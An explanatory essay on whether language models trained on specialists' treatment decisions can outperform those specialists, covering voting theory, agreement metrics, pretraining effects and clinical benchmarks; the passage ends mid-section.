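# Whether a language model can outperform the experts whose decisions it was trained on, and how to test it

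## What the claim says and why agreement with experts cannot test it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of general writing (pretraining) and can then adapt it to a narrower job with worked examples. In medicine, the easiest examples to find are often specialists' past decisions, each pairing a description of the patient with the treatment the specialist chose. A model adapted this way learns to imitate the specialists, but some researchers hold that it can make better decisions than they do.

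A model can outperform the people whose decisions it was trained on. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a chess program only on transcripts of games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in the transcripts. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2018), in *Who Said What*, show that a model can be better than the answers it was trained on when the errors in those answers are random. The usual score, the share of cases in which the model and the expert choose the same option, cannot show whether a particular model has outperformed its experts.

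### How a model learns from decisions

Suppose a family doctor refers a patient to a surgeon. The patient's condition may get worse or may settle by itself. The surgeon can operate now or review the patient in three months. The right option is the one that would leave the patient better off a year later. The hospital has several thousand such referrals on file, each with the surgeon's choice.

To train a model on this file, a developer feeds in the referral letter, the test results and the history. The model returns a probability for each option, say 0.6 for operating and 0.4 for waiting. The file shows that the surgeon waited, so the training procedure shifts the model's internal numbers slightly to make waiting more probable in cases like this one, then moves on to the next patient. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) gives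 the quantity that this procedure reduces as the average of −log p(y | x), where x is the case, y is the recorded answer and p is the probability the model gives to that answer. For this patient, the penalty is −log 0.4, or about 0.92, and it falls to about 0.69 if the probability of waiting rises to 0.5.

This formula doesn't include the patient's later health, so training pushes the model towards waiting even if the surgeon was wrong to wait.

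Where surgeons facing similar files split 70 to 30 in favour of operating, the penalty is lowest when the model gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The developer then uses a setting called temperature to control how these probabilities become a decision. At a temperature near zero, the model always gives its most probable answer, which here is to operate. This pools the surgeons' decisions by keeping the majority's choice and dropping the minority's. Such pooling is the main reason an imitator might outperform any one of the people it was trained on.

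### What the label records

The answer attached to a training case is its label, which in the surgical file is a decision made in practice. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on labels of this sort, the first treatments that oncologists documented for 950 patients at one university hospital system. Chen and colleagues list patient preferences, feasibility and institutional rules among the things that shape such decisions, in addition to clinical judgment. In the surgical file, a patient who refused surgery gets the same label, "wait", as one whom the surgeon advised to wait.

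Researchers can instead ask experts for an opinion on each case for the dataset, with no patient waiting on the answer. Guan and colleagues used gradings of retinal photographs by 54 eye doctors. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic generative large language model for treatment planning of colorectal cancer*, collected both kinds of label by having oncologists annotate 395 cases with the therapy the patient received and, separately, with every therapy they thought worth considering. A model could do well at reproducing the treatment given and badly at listing the reasonable options, or the reverse.

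The label can also be a later outcome, such as whether a patient regained consciousness and left hospital alive. A model fitted to outcomes learns to predict them rather than to imitate doctors, so the claim that it beats doctors is an ordinary claim about prediction. But *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a dataset contains the outcome only for the option someone chose, and that the recorded quantity is often a proxy for the one that matters, as when the cost of a patient's care is used to measure medical need.

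### Where the improvement could come from

The training method matters as much as the labels. The purest and most surprising form of the claim is about models trained on labels alone. Zhang and colleagues' chess program, for example, learned only from players' moves. If such a model beats the people who supplied its labels, the improvement must come from the way training combined their choices.

Medical language models seldom fit that description, because general pretraining comes first. Lyu and colleagues further trained an existing open model on 282 billion tokens (fragments of words) of mostly biomedical text, including 166 billion from one health system's clinical notes. They then adapted it with medical reasoning examples, questions drawn from treatment guidelines and the colorectal cases (316, including those set aside for validation). The finished model also searches the guidelines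 while it answers. If it chose better than the oncologists who labelled those few hundred cases, the improvement could come from the guidelines or the wider literature. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by distinguishing three ways a model can outperform its sources: removing errors from a skill, selecting the better source for each question, and generalising beyond what any source could do.

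A developer can also train the model with rewards, through reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. When the score comes from real-world results, it gives the model information that the experts' decisions never contained. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) cites running a test on computer code as a typical source of such a score. For the surgical model, the source would be the patient's health after a year. It is not surprising that a model with this feedback might outperform the experts it learned from.

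But a model trained with reinforcement learning has not necessarily learned from outcomes. Both cancer models were trained this way, and neither was rewarded according to what happened to patients. In Chen and colleagues' system, a second language model compares the proposed treatment with the one the oncologist documented. It gives full marks for an exact match and substantial credit for a clinically equivalent alternative. Lyu and colleagues give no reward unless the category of treatment matches the experts' annotation, and add credit for overlapping drugs. Both systems are therefore still trained to imitate experts. Chen and colleagues report a reward 18.82% above that of GPT-5.2, a much larger general model, which means their model came closer to the oncologists' documented information-gathering, reasoning and treatment. The reward does not measure whether patients would live longer.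 Li and Liu make the general point that the names of these methods describe the form of the training signal, while what a model can gain depends on the information the signal carries.

### Better than whom, at what, and for which patients

The claim that a model outperforms surgeons is incomplete without a definition of "surgeons", which could mean one picked at random, the best in the department, or a panel that votes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses the first comparison and defines the average annotator as one drawn at random from the pool. The choice of comparison can change whether the claim is true. If each surgeon is right in 80% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote of five is right in about 94%. A model that is right in 90% then does better than the average surgeon but worse than the panel. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman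 Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of such claims in language tasks, recommends that researchers state how they computed the human score and release individual answers, so that others can find the best and worst annotators.

Experts may disagree widely. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that the typical case divided physicians about as much as a 72 to 28 split would, while 11 of 12 language models gave the same answer in all ten repetitions. A model that gives the majority answer on a 72 to 28 case still disagrees with more than a quarter of the physicians.

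A claim that a model outperformed experts also needs to specify the measure. Lyu and colleagues asked five oncologists to rate treatment plans for 79 patients on a five-point scale, without telling them whether an oncologist or a model had written each plan. The model scored higher than the oncologists for completeness (3.91 against 3.52) and readability (4.46 against 4.19), but about the same for correctness (4.09 against 4.11) and safety (4.22 for both). Its composite score was higher, so "outperformed oncologists" is true of the composite but not of correctness, which most readers would take the phrase to mean.

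The claim also has to specify the patients. A model might choose better than surgeons for straightforward referrals but worse for people with heart disease, and a test set without heart disease patients would not show this. A complete version of the claim could be that, for adults referred to these hospitals with this condition, the model picks the right option more often than a surgeon drawn at random from the staff, where the right option is the one that leaves the patient better off after one year.

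### The arithmetic of agreement

Take that version and suppose someone knows the right option for every patient. The surgeon picks it in 80% of cases and the model in 90%. Their errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the surgeon is right or wrong. These are the expected counts for 100 patients.

| | Surgeon right | Surgeon wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 | 18 |
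| Model wrong | 8 | 2 |

With only two options, the surgeon and the model agree when both are right and when both are wrong, so they agree in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases. A perfect copy of the surgeon, mistakes included, would be right in 80% of cases and agree with the surgeon in 100%. Scoring by agreement would therefore put the copy 26 points ahead of the model, even though the model is right more often.

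Whether the errors are independent affects the size of that gap but not its direction. Even if the model erred only on patients whom the surgeon also got wrong, it would disagree with the surgeon in at least 10% of cases, because it is right in that many more cases. A model that never erred would agree with the surgeon in 80% of cases.

The model's accuracy also cannot be calculated from its agreement rate. Suppose the model agrees with a surgeon in 74 of 100 cases, and the surgeon is right in 80. If the model is right in 20 of the 26 disagreements, its accuracy is 94%. If it is right in none of them, its accuracy is 54%, barely better than chance. Agreement of 74% is consistent with both figures and with those in between. In practice, the surgeon's accuracy is also unknown.

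Agreement with the surgeon ranks models correctly by accuracy if their errors are all independent of the surgeon's. In that case, a model that is 80% accurate agrees with the surgeon 68% of the time, and one that is 90% accurate agrees 74% of the time. But a model trained on the surgeon's own decisions is especially unlikely to make independent errors. Its agreement score may rise because it has learned more surgery or because it has learned the surgeon's habits, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

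Perfect agreement with experts is also an odd target because experts often disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions. Guan and colleagues report that eye doctors grading the same retinal image agreed with one another 55.4% of the time, and that a doctor who regraded an image later gave the same grade 70.7% of the time.

Regulators of medical tests have faced the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends that manufacturers describe a new test's accuracy only when they have compared it with a reference standard, the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. If they compare it with a lesser method, they should report the result as agreement. The FDA warns that if the new test is better than the method it is compared with, "the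 agreement will be poor". Agreement will also be poor if the new test is bad, and the FDA sees no statistical way to distinguish the two cases.

Xu and colleagues offer a partial solution that depends on two assumptions. They compute a ceiling for the average expert's accuracy, roughly the square root of the rate at which pairs of experts agree, which holds if experts tend to be right on the same cases. They also compute a floor for the model's accuracy, which is its agreement with the experts' pooled answer. The floor holds only if, where the pooled answer is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If both assumptions hold and the floor is above the ceiling, the model beats the average expert. In the surgical example, the ceiling is about 82% and the model agrees with a five-surgeon vote in about 85% of cases, so the method correctly shows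 that the model beats the average surgeon. But a perfect copy of the five-surgeon vote would have a floor of 100%, even though it is wrong in 6% of cases. The copy breaks the second assumption because it repeats the vote's errors, and any model trained on experts' labels may break it to some degree. Xu and colleagues advise collecting a small set of true answers as a check.

*When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) focuses on the disagreements, which here are the 26 patients for whom the model and the surgeon chose differently. It proposes settling them with a "fair umpire", meaning further evidence that may be imperfect but is not biased towards either side, such as how the patient later fared. If this evidence supports the model in 18 cases and the surgeon in 8, the model is the better decider, although the comparison does not reveal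 the two patients whom both got wrong.

### Why treatment is a hard case

When a model and a surgeon disagree about whether to operate, we can see the outcome of only the choice that was made. Once the surgeon has operated, nobody can find out how that patient would have done by waiting, whereas a chess program can play another game from the same position. This can leave a large share of the outcomes unknown. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) covers 2,676 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors withdrew life support from 1,650 of them, and nobody can learn which of those patients would have recovered.

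Patients also differ in ways that their referral letters do not record. The surgeon may have noticed that a patient could barely climb onto the examination couch, while the model had only the letter. Two patients with identical letters can therefore need different treatment, and in some of the 26 disagreements the surgeon may have had information that the model lacked.

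## Theory: how copying many experts can give better decisions than any one of them

Zhang and colleagues used a simplified setting to work out when a model trained only on experts' decisions can make better decisions than the experts. They called this effect transcendence.

### Why plain copying cannot beat the best expert

The setting has k experts, and expert i gives answer y to case x with probability fᵢ(y | x). For example, a surgeon who would always operate on a particular patient does so with probability 1, and one who is equally likely to operate or not does so with probability 0.5. Each case in the dataset has an answer from one expert, chosen uniformly at random.

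Every answer also has a reward, r(x, y), which measures how good it is. In the surgical example the reward can be 1 for the right option and 0 for the wrong one, so an expert's average reward R is the share of cases that expert gets right. Transcendence then means that

R(model) > max(R(f₁), …, R(fₖ)).

The comparison is with the best expert in the data.

Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and a model that can fit any pattern. Training then ends with the model's probabilities equal to the average of the experts' probabilities, called the mixture:

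f̄(y | x) = (1/k) × (f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)).

They prove in Proposition 1 that a model which draws its answers from this mixture can never beat the best expert. Drawing from the mixture is equivalent to picking an expert at random and copying them, so the model's average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If three surgeons are right in 85%, 80% and 75% of cases, the model is right in 80%. Collecting more decisions or building a larger model would not raise that figure, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and model capacity.

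### Why the most probable answer can

The model can avoid this limit by always giving its most probable answer. Language models usually apply a temperature τ by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the mixture for a patient is 0.7 for operating and 0.3 for waiting, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged, 0.5 raises the probability of operating to 0.84, and 0.2 raises it to 0.99.

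If each surgeon has a fixed opinion on each case, the mixture gives each option a probability equal to the share of surgeons who favour it, so the most probable answer is the one with the most votes. By Proposition 2, the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if the most probable answer does. Whether the answer with the most votes beats the best expert is an older question about voting, which the proposition leaves open.

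The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 theorem covers a choice between two options by voters who are all right with the same probability, above one half, and whose errors are independent (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under these conditions, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100%. If five surgeons are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, exactly three are right in 20.5% of cases, exactly four in 41.0% and all five in 32.8%. The majority is right in all of these cases, so its accuracy is 94.2%.

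Real surgeons share some of their errors. Suppose one case in ten misleads all of them, perhaps because a scan appears to show a problem that isn't there, and that each is 80% accurate on the rest, with independent errors. Each surgeon is then right in 0.9 × 80% = 72% of all cases, and a majority vote of five is right in 0.9 × 94.2% = 84.8%.

| Surgeons voting | Vote right, independent errors | Vote right, one case in ten misleads everyone |
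|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 88.2% |
| Limit | 100% | 90% |

Adding more surgeons never raises the last column above 90%. According to the encyclopedia, the general limit is the probability that the facts the voters share point towards the right answer, plus half the probability that they point neither way. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a theorem of this kind and concluded that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

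Voting can also reduce accuracy in the misleading cases. If a scan is so confusing that each surgeon has only a 30% chance of being right, a majority vote of five is right 16% of the time. A model that gives the most probable answer will then be wrong more often than the surgeons it copied, and it will give the same wrong answer every time.

According to the encyclopedia, a common cause is enough to correlate votes, so surgeons can make correlated errors even if they never discuss their cases. They read the same scans and referral letters, and many trained from the same textbooks. The 94.2% figure is therefore too high for almost any real department, though nobody can say by how much without knowing the right answers.

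### When one expert is much better than the rest

The surgeons in the table are equally good, which makes it easier for the vote to be more accurate than the best of them. Suppose instead that one surgeon is right in 95% of cases and four are right in 70%, with independent errors. The majority vote of the five is then right in 90.3% of cases. That is better than the average surgeon (75%) but worse than the best one, so there is no transcendence by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

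*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) found the same pattern in groups of AI models. In a forecasting task, Google's Gemini alone was more accurate than the group. When the models looked for sabotage in transcripts, the best model's lead over the group was small enough to be due to chance. These groups deliberated, so they are only loosely comparable to a vote.

A developer who knows which expert supplied each label can do better than an equal vote. Guan and colleagues gave their network a separate output for each eye doctor and learned how much weight to give each output, which improved on training with the doctors' average opinion. But the network learned those weights by predicting what other doctors said about the same image, so a doctor who was right when colleagues shared an error would look unreliable.

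### Removing the errors of a single expert

A model can sometimes outperform an expert even when it was trained on that expert alone. Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 3 concerns one expert who gives a random answer with some probability and otherwise gives the best one. For example, a surgeon might know the right option for every patient but, because of tiredness or distraction, pick at random 40% of the time. With two options, half of those random picks are right, so the surgeon is right 80% of the time on every type of case. A model that always gives the surgeon's most probable answer is right every time.

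This is better than the 94.2% from five surgeons with the same accuracy. The difference is that the five had fixed opinions, so a surgeon who got a case wrong would get it wrong again. Training on one person's record can remove occasional slips, but correcting a habitual error requires enough colleagues who don't make it. The eye doctors who changed their own grades on a second look show that some expert inconsistency is the kind that training can remove.

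### Relying on the expert who knows the area

Abreu and colleagues call the removal of individual errors "skill denoising" and treat it as one of three routes to transcendence. It requires all the experts to see the same mix of cases, and the model to face the kinds of cases found in its training data. They get the other two routes by dropping these requirements one at a time.

Even when all the experts see the same mix of cases, a model trained on specialists can outperform each of them. In Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 4, each expert is right about one kind of case and guesses on everything else. With five surgeons, five equally common kinds of referral and two options, each surgeon is right in 60% of cases. For any given patient, one surgeon knows the answer and the other four split evenly, so the right option has a probability of 0.6 in the mixture and the model always picks it.

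That result depends on the non-specialists guessing. Abreu and colleagues point out that people outside a field often share popular misconceptions about it. If the four non-specialists choose the right option for heart patients only 30% of the time, its probability in the mixture falls to (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5 = 0.44, so the model chooses the wrong option for all of those patients.

The remedy is for the heart surgeon to supply more of the labels for heart patients. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. They replace the equal weights in the mixture with g(i | x), the probability that a case like x came from expert i:

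f̄(y | x) = g(1 | x) × f₁(y | x) + … + g(k | x) × fₖ(y | x).

In the example, the model makes the right decisions for heart patients once their specialist handles more than about 29% of them. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives a similar case in which a paediatric radiologist labels children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labels animals' scans. A model trained on both sets could outperform either radiologist across the whole collection. Cunningham adds that the effect reverses on topics where the least knowledgeable people talk the most.

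Abreu and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 states what this route requires when there are two experts, a and b, and the model draws its answers from the mixture. Writing r(a, x) for expert a's expected reward on case x, the model can beat both experts only if

E[(r(a, x) − r(b, x)) × (g(a | x) − g(b | x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test cases. In words, each expert must tend to supply more of the labels in the cases where that expert is the better of the two.

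Suppose surgeon a is right for 90% of heart patients and 60% of other patients, surgeon b is right for 60% and 90%, and the two groups are the same size. Each surgeon would be right for 75% of all patients. If each handles 80% of the patients in the group they are better at, the product in the theorem is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for both groups, and the model is right in 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84% of cases. The model is then more accurate than both surgeons even at a temperature of 1, which Proposition 1 rules out when every expert is equally likely to label every case. If patients are assigned at random, the second factor is zero and the model's accuracy falls to 75%.

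The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose surgeon a is right in 90% of all cases, surgeon b is right in 50%, and a treats 70% of the patients. The product is positive, at 0.16, but the model is right in only 78% of cases, compared with 90% for surgeon a.

The hospital is already right 84% of the time, as often as the model, because its patients mostly see the surgeon who knows their condition. The model therefore adds nothing to the existing arrangement, even though it beats both surgeons across all patients. Cunningham separates four comparators: the average person's error, the error of everyone's averaged answer, the best person, and the best person for each question. Imitation can easily beat any of the first three by removing noise and combining expertise, Cunningham argues, but beating the fourth takes something more. A hospital that usually sends patients to the right surgeon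 is close to the fourth.

### Combining knowledge that no single expert holds

The remaining route, skill generalisation, concerns cases unlike any that the experts labelled. For example, one pharmacist might note that drug A blocks an enzyme, and another that the same enzyme clears drug B from the body. A model trained on both sets of notes could infer that A raises the level of B, even though neither pharmacist wrote this.

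Abreu and colleagues explain why a model might learn to join facts instead of memorising them. Here, the first two statements are single facts and the third is a combined fact. A model that memorises needs a separate entry for every combined fact in its training data, while a model that joins facts needs one entry for each single fact, plus a joining rule of fixed size. If there are 10,000 single facts and the rule is as large as 500 entries, joining becomes the simpler solution once the training data contain more than 10,500 combined facts. Each of those combined facts must fall within one expert's knowledge, since nobody can write down a combination they don't know. Once the model has learned to join facts from these examples, it can also join facts known to different experts.

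The argument assumes that training favours the simplest solution that fits the data, and that the experts' statements are all correct. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments, this route worked much less reliably than the other two. In medicine, combining a cardiologist's advice with a kidney specialist's may also fail to give the right treatment for someone with both heart and kidney disease, because treating one condition can aggravate the other.

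Of the three routes, only this one could produce an answer that none of the experts had. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

### What the model can add from outside the labels

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts an OpenAI experiment in which a strong model (GPT-4 level), fine-tuned only on the answers of a weak one (GPT-2 level), made up a substantial part of the performance gap between them. The usual explanation is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the weak model's answers mostly show it which task to do.

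*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much pretraining matters by fine-tuning versions of a language model saved at different stages of pretraining on the same labels from a smaller model. It used 154 stages of one language model and 317 of another. The task was to judge which chatbot replies were more helpful or harmless. The early stages, including roughly the first 15 of the 154, failed to beat the smaller model. Later stages did, and the gain then levelled off.

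Their theory suggests why the gain stops. Its upper bound on the student's final distance from the truth includes the term 2φ²/μ², where φ is a limit on the systematic bias in the supervisor's labels and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the truth. Doubling φ quadruples this term, and further training on the same labels doesn't remove it. Systematic bias plays much the same role as shared error does in a vote. The mathematics uses a very simple stand-in for pretraining, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge other theories in which a student beats its teacher without pretraining, for example because it has a more capable architecture.

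The surgical model's pretraining data might include trial reports showing that an operation the surgeons favour does little good. Those reports could correct an error all the surgeons share, which a vote among them cannot do. But doctors also wrote much of the medical text, and if it repeats the surgeons' misconception, pretraining will reinforce it.

Rewards based on patients' outcomes can also correct an error that experts share, but not when every expert always makes it. If every surgeon operates on a certain kind of patient, the hospital's records include no such patients who waited, so the recorded outcomes can't show that waiting would have been better.

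Researchers can find out where an improvement came from by testing three models on the same patients: the base model before training on any labels, the fine-tuned model, and a simple statistical model fitted to the same labels with no pretraining. Suppose the best surgeon is right in 80% of cases. These invented results would point to different sources.

| Base model | Simple model | Fine-tuned model | Likely source of the gain |
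|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88% | 88% | Pooling the surgeons' decisions |
| 88% | 79% | 88% | Pretraining |
| 76% | 82% | 90% | Both |

The comparison has weaknesses because a simple model may do badly if it can't read a referral letter, which has nothing to do with medical knowledge, and a base model may do badly if the researchers gave it poor instructions. If the developer also used outcome rewards, the study needs to test the model from just before that stage too. Yao and colleagues' experiments also include the same model fine-tuned on true answers, a useful benchmark that shows how much errors in the labels worsen performance. All of these tests need a reference standard independent of the surgeons' decisions.

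### One label per patient, and different patients for each expert

In a hospital's records, each patient usually has one surgeon and one decision. Zhang and colleagues' theory allows for this, because with unlimited data, recording one randomly chosen expert's answer to each case is as informative as recording every expert's answer. But real data are limited, and hardly any two patients are identical. Zhang and colleagues note that even in chess, most mid-game positions appear only once in the data. The "vote" on a patient is therefore among decisions about other patients whom the model treats as similar.

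A model can be much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Guan and colleagues corrupted the labels on a standard set of handwritten digits, with one label per image. When half of the labels were wrong, the trained network misread only 2.29% of new images, and when 80% were wrong it misread 8.23%. The network could still learn the right digits at 80% because the wrong labels were spread over the nine other digits at about 9% each, so the right label was still the most common at 20%. When there are only two options, such as operating or waiting, every wrong label falls on the same option, and the most common label is wrong as soon as more than half the labels are.

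*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) shows that when labellers are good enough, a fixed budget is better spent labelling many cases once than fewer cases several times. Its method can estimate how good each labeller is, even when each case has only one label, by checking how often that person agrees with the model's predictions. The proof assumes that cases are assigned to labellers at random and that a labeller's error rate depends only on the true answer, so cases with the same answer are equally hard. Hospital records break both assumptions, because patients reach surgeons according to their condition and its severity, and surgeons make more mistakes on difficult cases.

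If one surgeon in a department of five sees nearly all the patients over 80 and operates on too few of them, the training data contains too few decisions by the other four to offset that habit. The model may then learn that older patients should wait.

Limited data also make it possible to train for too long. A large network can eventually memorise each patient's label, errors included, and then it no longer pools the surgeons' decisions at all. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a small student network learning from a weaker teacher and found that, with plentiful data, the student corrected the teacher's errors early in training but could get worse later. In simulations, Yao and colleagues also saw the student slowly fall back towards the teacher's level. A developer who decides when to stop training by checking agreement with the surgeons may therefore stop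 too late.

All of this theory treats the minority's decisions as noise, but a surgeon in the minority may have noticed something the letter left out.

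## Differences between patients: when disagreement among experts is information

Suppose hundreds of patients have referral letters that are identical in every detail a model could use. 70% of them need the operation, and 30% should wait because they are too frail to recover well from it. Frailty is an unrecorded feature because the letters don't mention it, but a surgeon may notice it when the patient walks into the room.

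The surgeons notice the frailty in a share q of the frail patients and otherwise choose to operate. In 10% of all cases they also slip, at random, and pick the opposite of what they intended. They are therefore right for 90% of the patients who need surgery. They are also right for 90% of the frail patients whose frailty they notice, but for only 10% of the others, because then only a slip leads them to wait. Their overall accuracy is

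0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q)) = 0.66 + 0.24q.

The surgeons operate on at least 66% of these patients, whatever the value of q. A model that gives the most probable answer therefore always recommends surgery, which is right for 70% of the patients. The model is right more often than the surgeons only if q is below one sixth. If the surgeons notice every frail patient, they are right 90% of the time.

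The minority's decisions here include both slips and correct responses to frailty, and the model discards them all. A panel of surgeons who had all examined the same patient would not have this problem. If each of five surgeons notices the frailty and slips independently 10% of the time, their majority is right 99% of the time. The model instead combines decisions about different patients, most of them sturdier, so the majority decision it learns is the one that suits sturdier patients.

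Raising the temperature to 1 doesn't help, because the model then waits as often as the surgeons do, but for patients picked at random. When q is 0.5, both wait in 22% of cases, but the surgeons are right in 78% of cases and the model in 61%.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that no learning algorithm is likely to remove the need for experts who have information missing from its training data. It adds that the practical question is often whether human judgment can improve the best available algorithm, regardless of which is more accurate on average. In the example, a surgeon who followed the model except when they noticed frailty, and applied this rule without error, would be right in 70% + 30% × q of cases, which is better than the model or the surgeons alone whenever q is above zero.

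### What the record leaves out

Frailty is a realistic example. *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* reports that clinicians often don't assess how well patients function in daily life, and often don't record it when they do. For *On paper it was a surgical success*, researchers asked specialists about cases in which a patient's circumstances had changed the care. In 72% of 25 such cases, something the patient said alerted the specialist to those circumstances, often an objection to a proposed treatment. Non-verbal cues, such as physical ability or emotion, played a part in 12%. These are cases the specialists remembered and chose to describe, so they don't show how often specialists miss such cues.

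Records can also contain things that never happened. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* cites studies in which actors visited doctors while posing as patients. In these studies, nearly a third of the examination steps in the doctors' notes had not taken place.

### Risk, benefit and preference

Patients with the same letter can differ in their risk of a bad outcome without treatment. A patient whose symptoms have already begun to settle has less to gain from surgery.

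Patients can also differ in how much they benefit from surgery, which is their risk if they wait minus their risk if they have surgery. Suppose two patients each have a 40% chance of a bad year if they wait. Surgery would cut this to 20% for one but raise it to 45% for the other, who is frail. The benefit is 20 percentage points for the first patient and −5 for the second. A model that perfectly predicted the risk of waiting would still give them the same score. Benefit is also harder to learn than risk, because each patient's record contains the outcome of only one option.

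Finally, patients can want different things. Suppose an operation relieves pain in 80% of patients, compared with 50% of those who wait, but leaves 10% with a weak hand. Surgery then raises the chance of pain relief by 30 percentage points and the risk of a weak hand by 10. It is the better choice for patients who consider a weak hand less than three times as bad as continuing pain, but a violinist might consider it worse than that and do better to wait. Researchers can estimate the percentages from outcome data, but they have to ask the patient how bad a weak hand would be. A study that scores one option as right for everyone with the same letter will therefore count some good decisions as errors.

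### When doctors weigh the same facts differently

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* tested cases with no single right answer. In each of 50 written cases, 25 US physicians chose between two medically reasonable options, such as continuing intensive care for a very premature baby or switching to comfort care. The study measured disagreement by entropy, which for two options is

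H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share choosing one of them. H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when opinion splits evenly. The physicians' median was 0.855 (a 72 to 28 split), and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option won more than 70% of them. For 11 of the 12 language models, the median was zero.

The models ran at a temperature of 1, so a model that had learned how the physicians split should have varied its answers. The models' answers also varied no more on cases that divided the physicians more (the average correlation was −0.005). These were general-purpose models that weren't trained to imitate this panel, but the results show that a model can answer a divisive question consistently even without a low temperature.

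Every case stated the wishes of the patient or the patient's representative, and all the physicians read the same text, so unrecorded features of the patient can't explain why they disagreed. Some of the disagreement probably reflects how they weigh a patient's wishes against medical benefit, harm and fairness. The study estimated these weights from the choices that physicians and models made. Respect for the patient's wishes received 44% of the weight in the physicians' pooled decisions, 31% in those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 6% in those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a July 2026 rerun with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 12%. The weights are rough, because the top-ranked value changed for half of the models when other physicians re-labelled which values each option served. Each physician also answered each case only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from stable priorities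 rather than passing moods.

A consistent model could still serve patients well if it responded to what each one wanted. The same study reversed statements of value in the cases, for example by making a patient prefer treatment B to treatment A. This changed 23% of the answers from three models, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original question. Not every reversal should change the decision, so 23% isn't necessarily too low.

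Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, added patient statements such as "quality of life matters more than length of life" to two clinical cases. Four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their own ratings of the recommended treatment's aggressiveness shifted by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. One model's ratings always moved in the expected direction, while another's did so in only five of every eight comparisons. This is a pilot with two cases and no clinician checking the ratings, but it suggests that a model's claim to have considered a patient's wishes is weak evidence that those wishes affected the recommendation.

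### When the important fact is in the record

A model can also fail to use a feature that is in the record. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (Cho, Zhang and Chunara, 2026) introduces a test of this called ClinPivot. Each question starts with a disease and a drug that treats it, then adds a fact about the patient, such as an allergy or another medicine. The model chooses from up to six treatments. The new fact usually rules out the original drug. In about one question in eight, the right answer is to keep the standard treatment rather than switch to a plausible alternative with weaker support.

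Six large models scored between 62% and 69% on ClinPivot, compared with 93% to 96% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. DeepSeek R1 came second on MedQA but second to last on ClinPivot. The ClinPivot scores may understate the models' ability, because the right answers come from a database of links between drugs and diseases rather than from treatment guidelines. The wrong options can include other drugs for the same disease, so a model might lose a mark for an acceptable choice. The models date from 2024 to 2026, and newer ones may do better.

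Cho and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on overlapping medical facts in two formats. Its ClinPivot score was 62.5% before training, 61.1% after training on questions and answers, and 70.9% after training on treatment decisions. Training on decisions can therefore teach a model to act on a constraint, but only if the constraint is recorded. ClinPivot doesn't include disease severity or patients' preferences.

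A model may also rely too much on an earlier opinion. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested this by having a model estimate whether intensive-care patients would need a ventilator within 24 hours. With each patient's current data held fixed, raising the earlier risk estimate that came with it from 10% to 90% raised the model's estimate by 26 percentage points on average. The main model was small (Qwen3-8B), but the result is a reason for caution with any system that reads referral letters, since these often include the referring doctor's opinion.

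A model can also be wrong to change its answer. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, altered the patient's gender or the writing style in medical queries where neither should have affected treatment. Four models, including GPT-4, changed their advice more than human readers did, though the readers were medical students rather than experienced doctors.

### Better on average, worse for some patients

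Suppose 20 of every 100 patients have heart disease, and that their letters say so.

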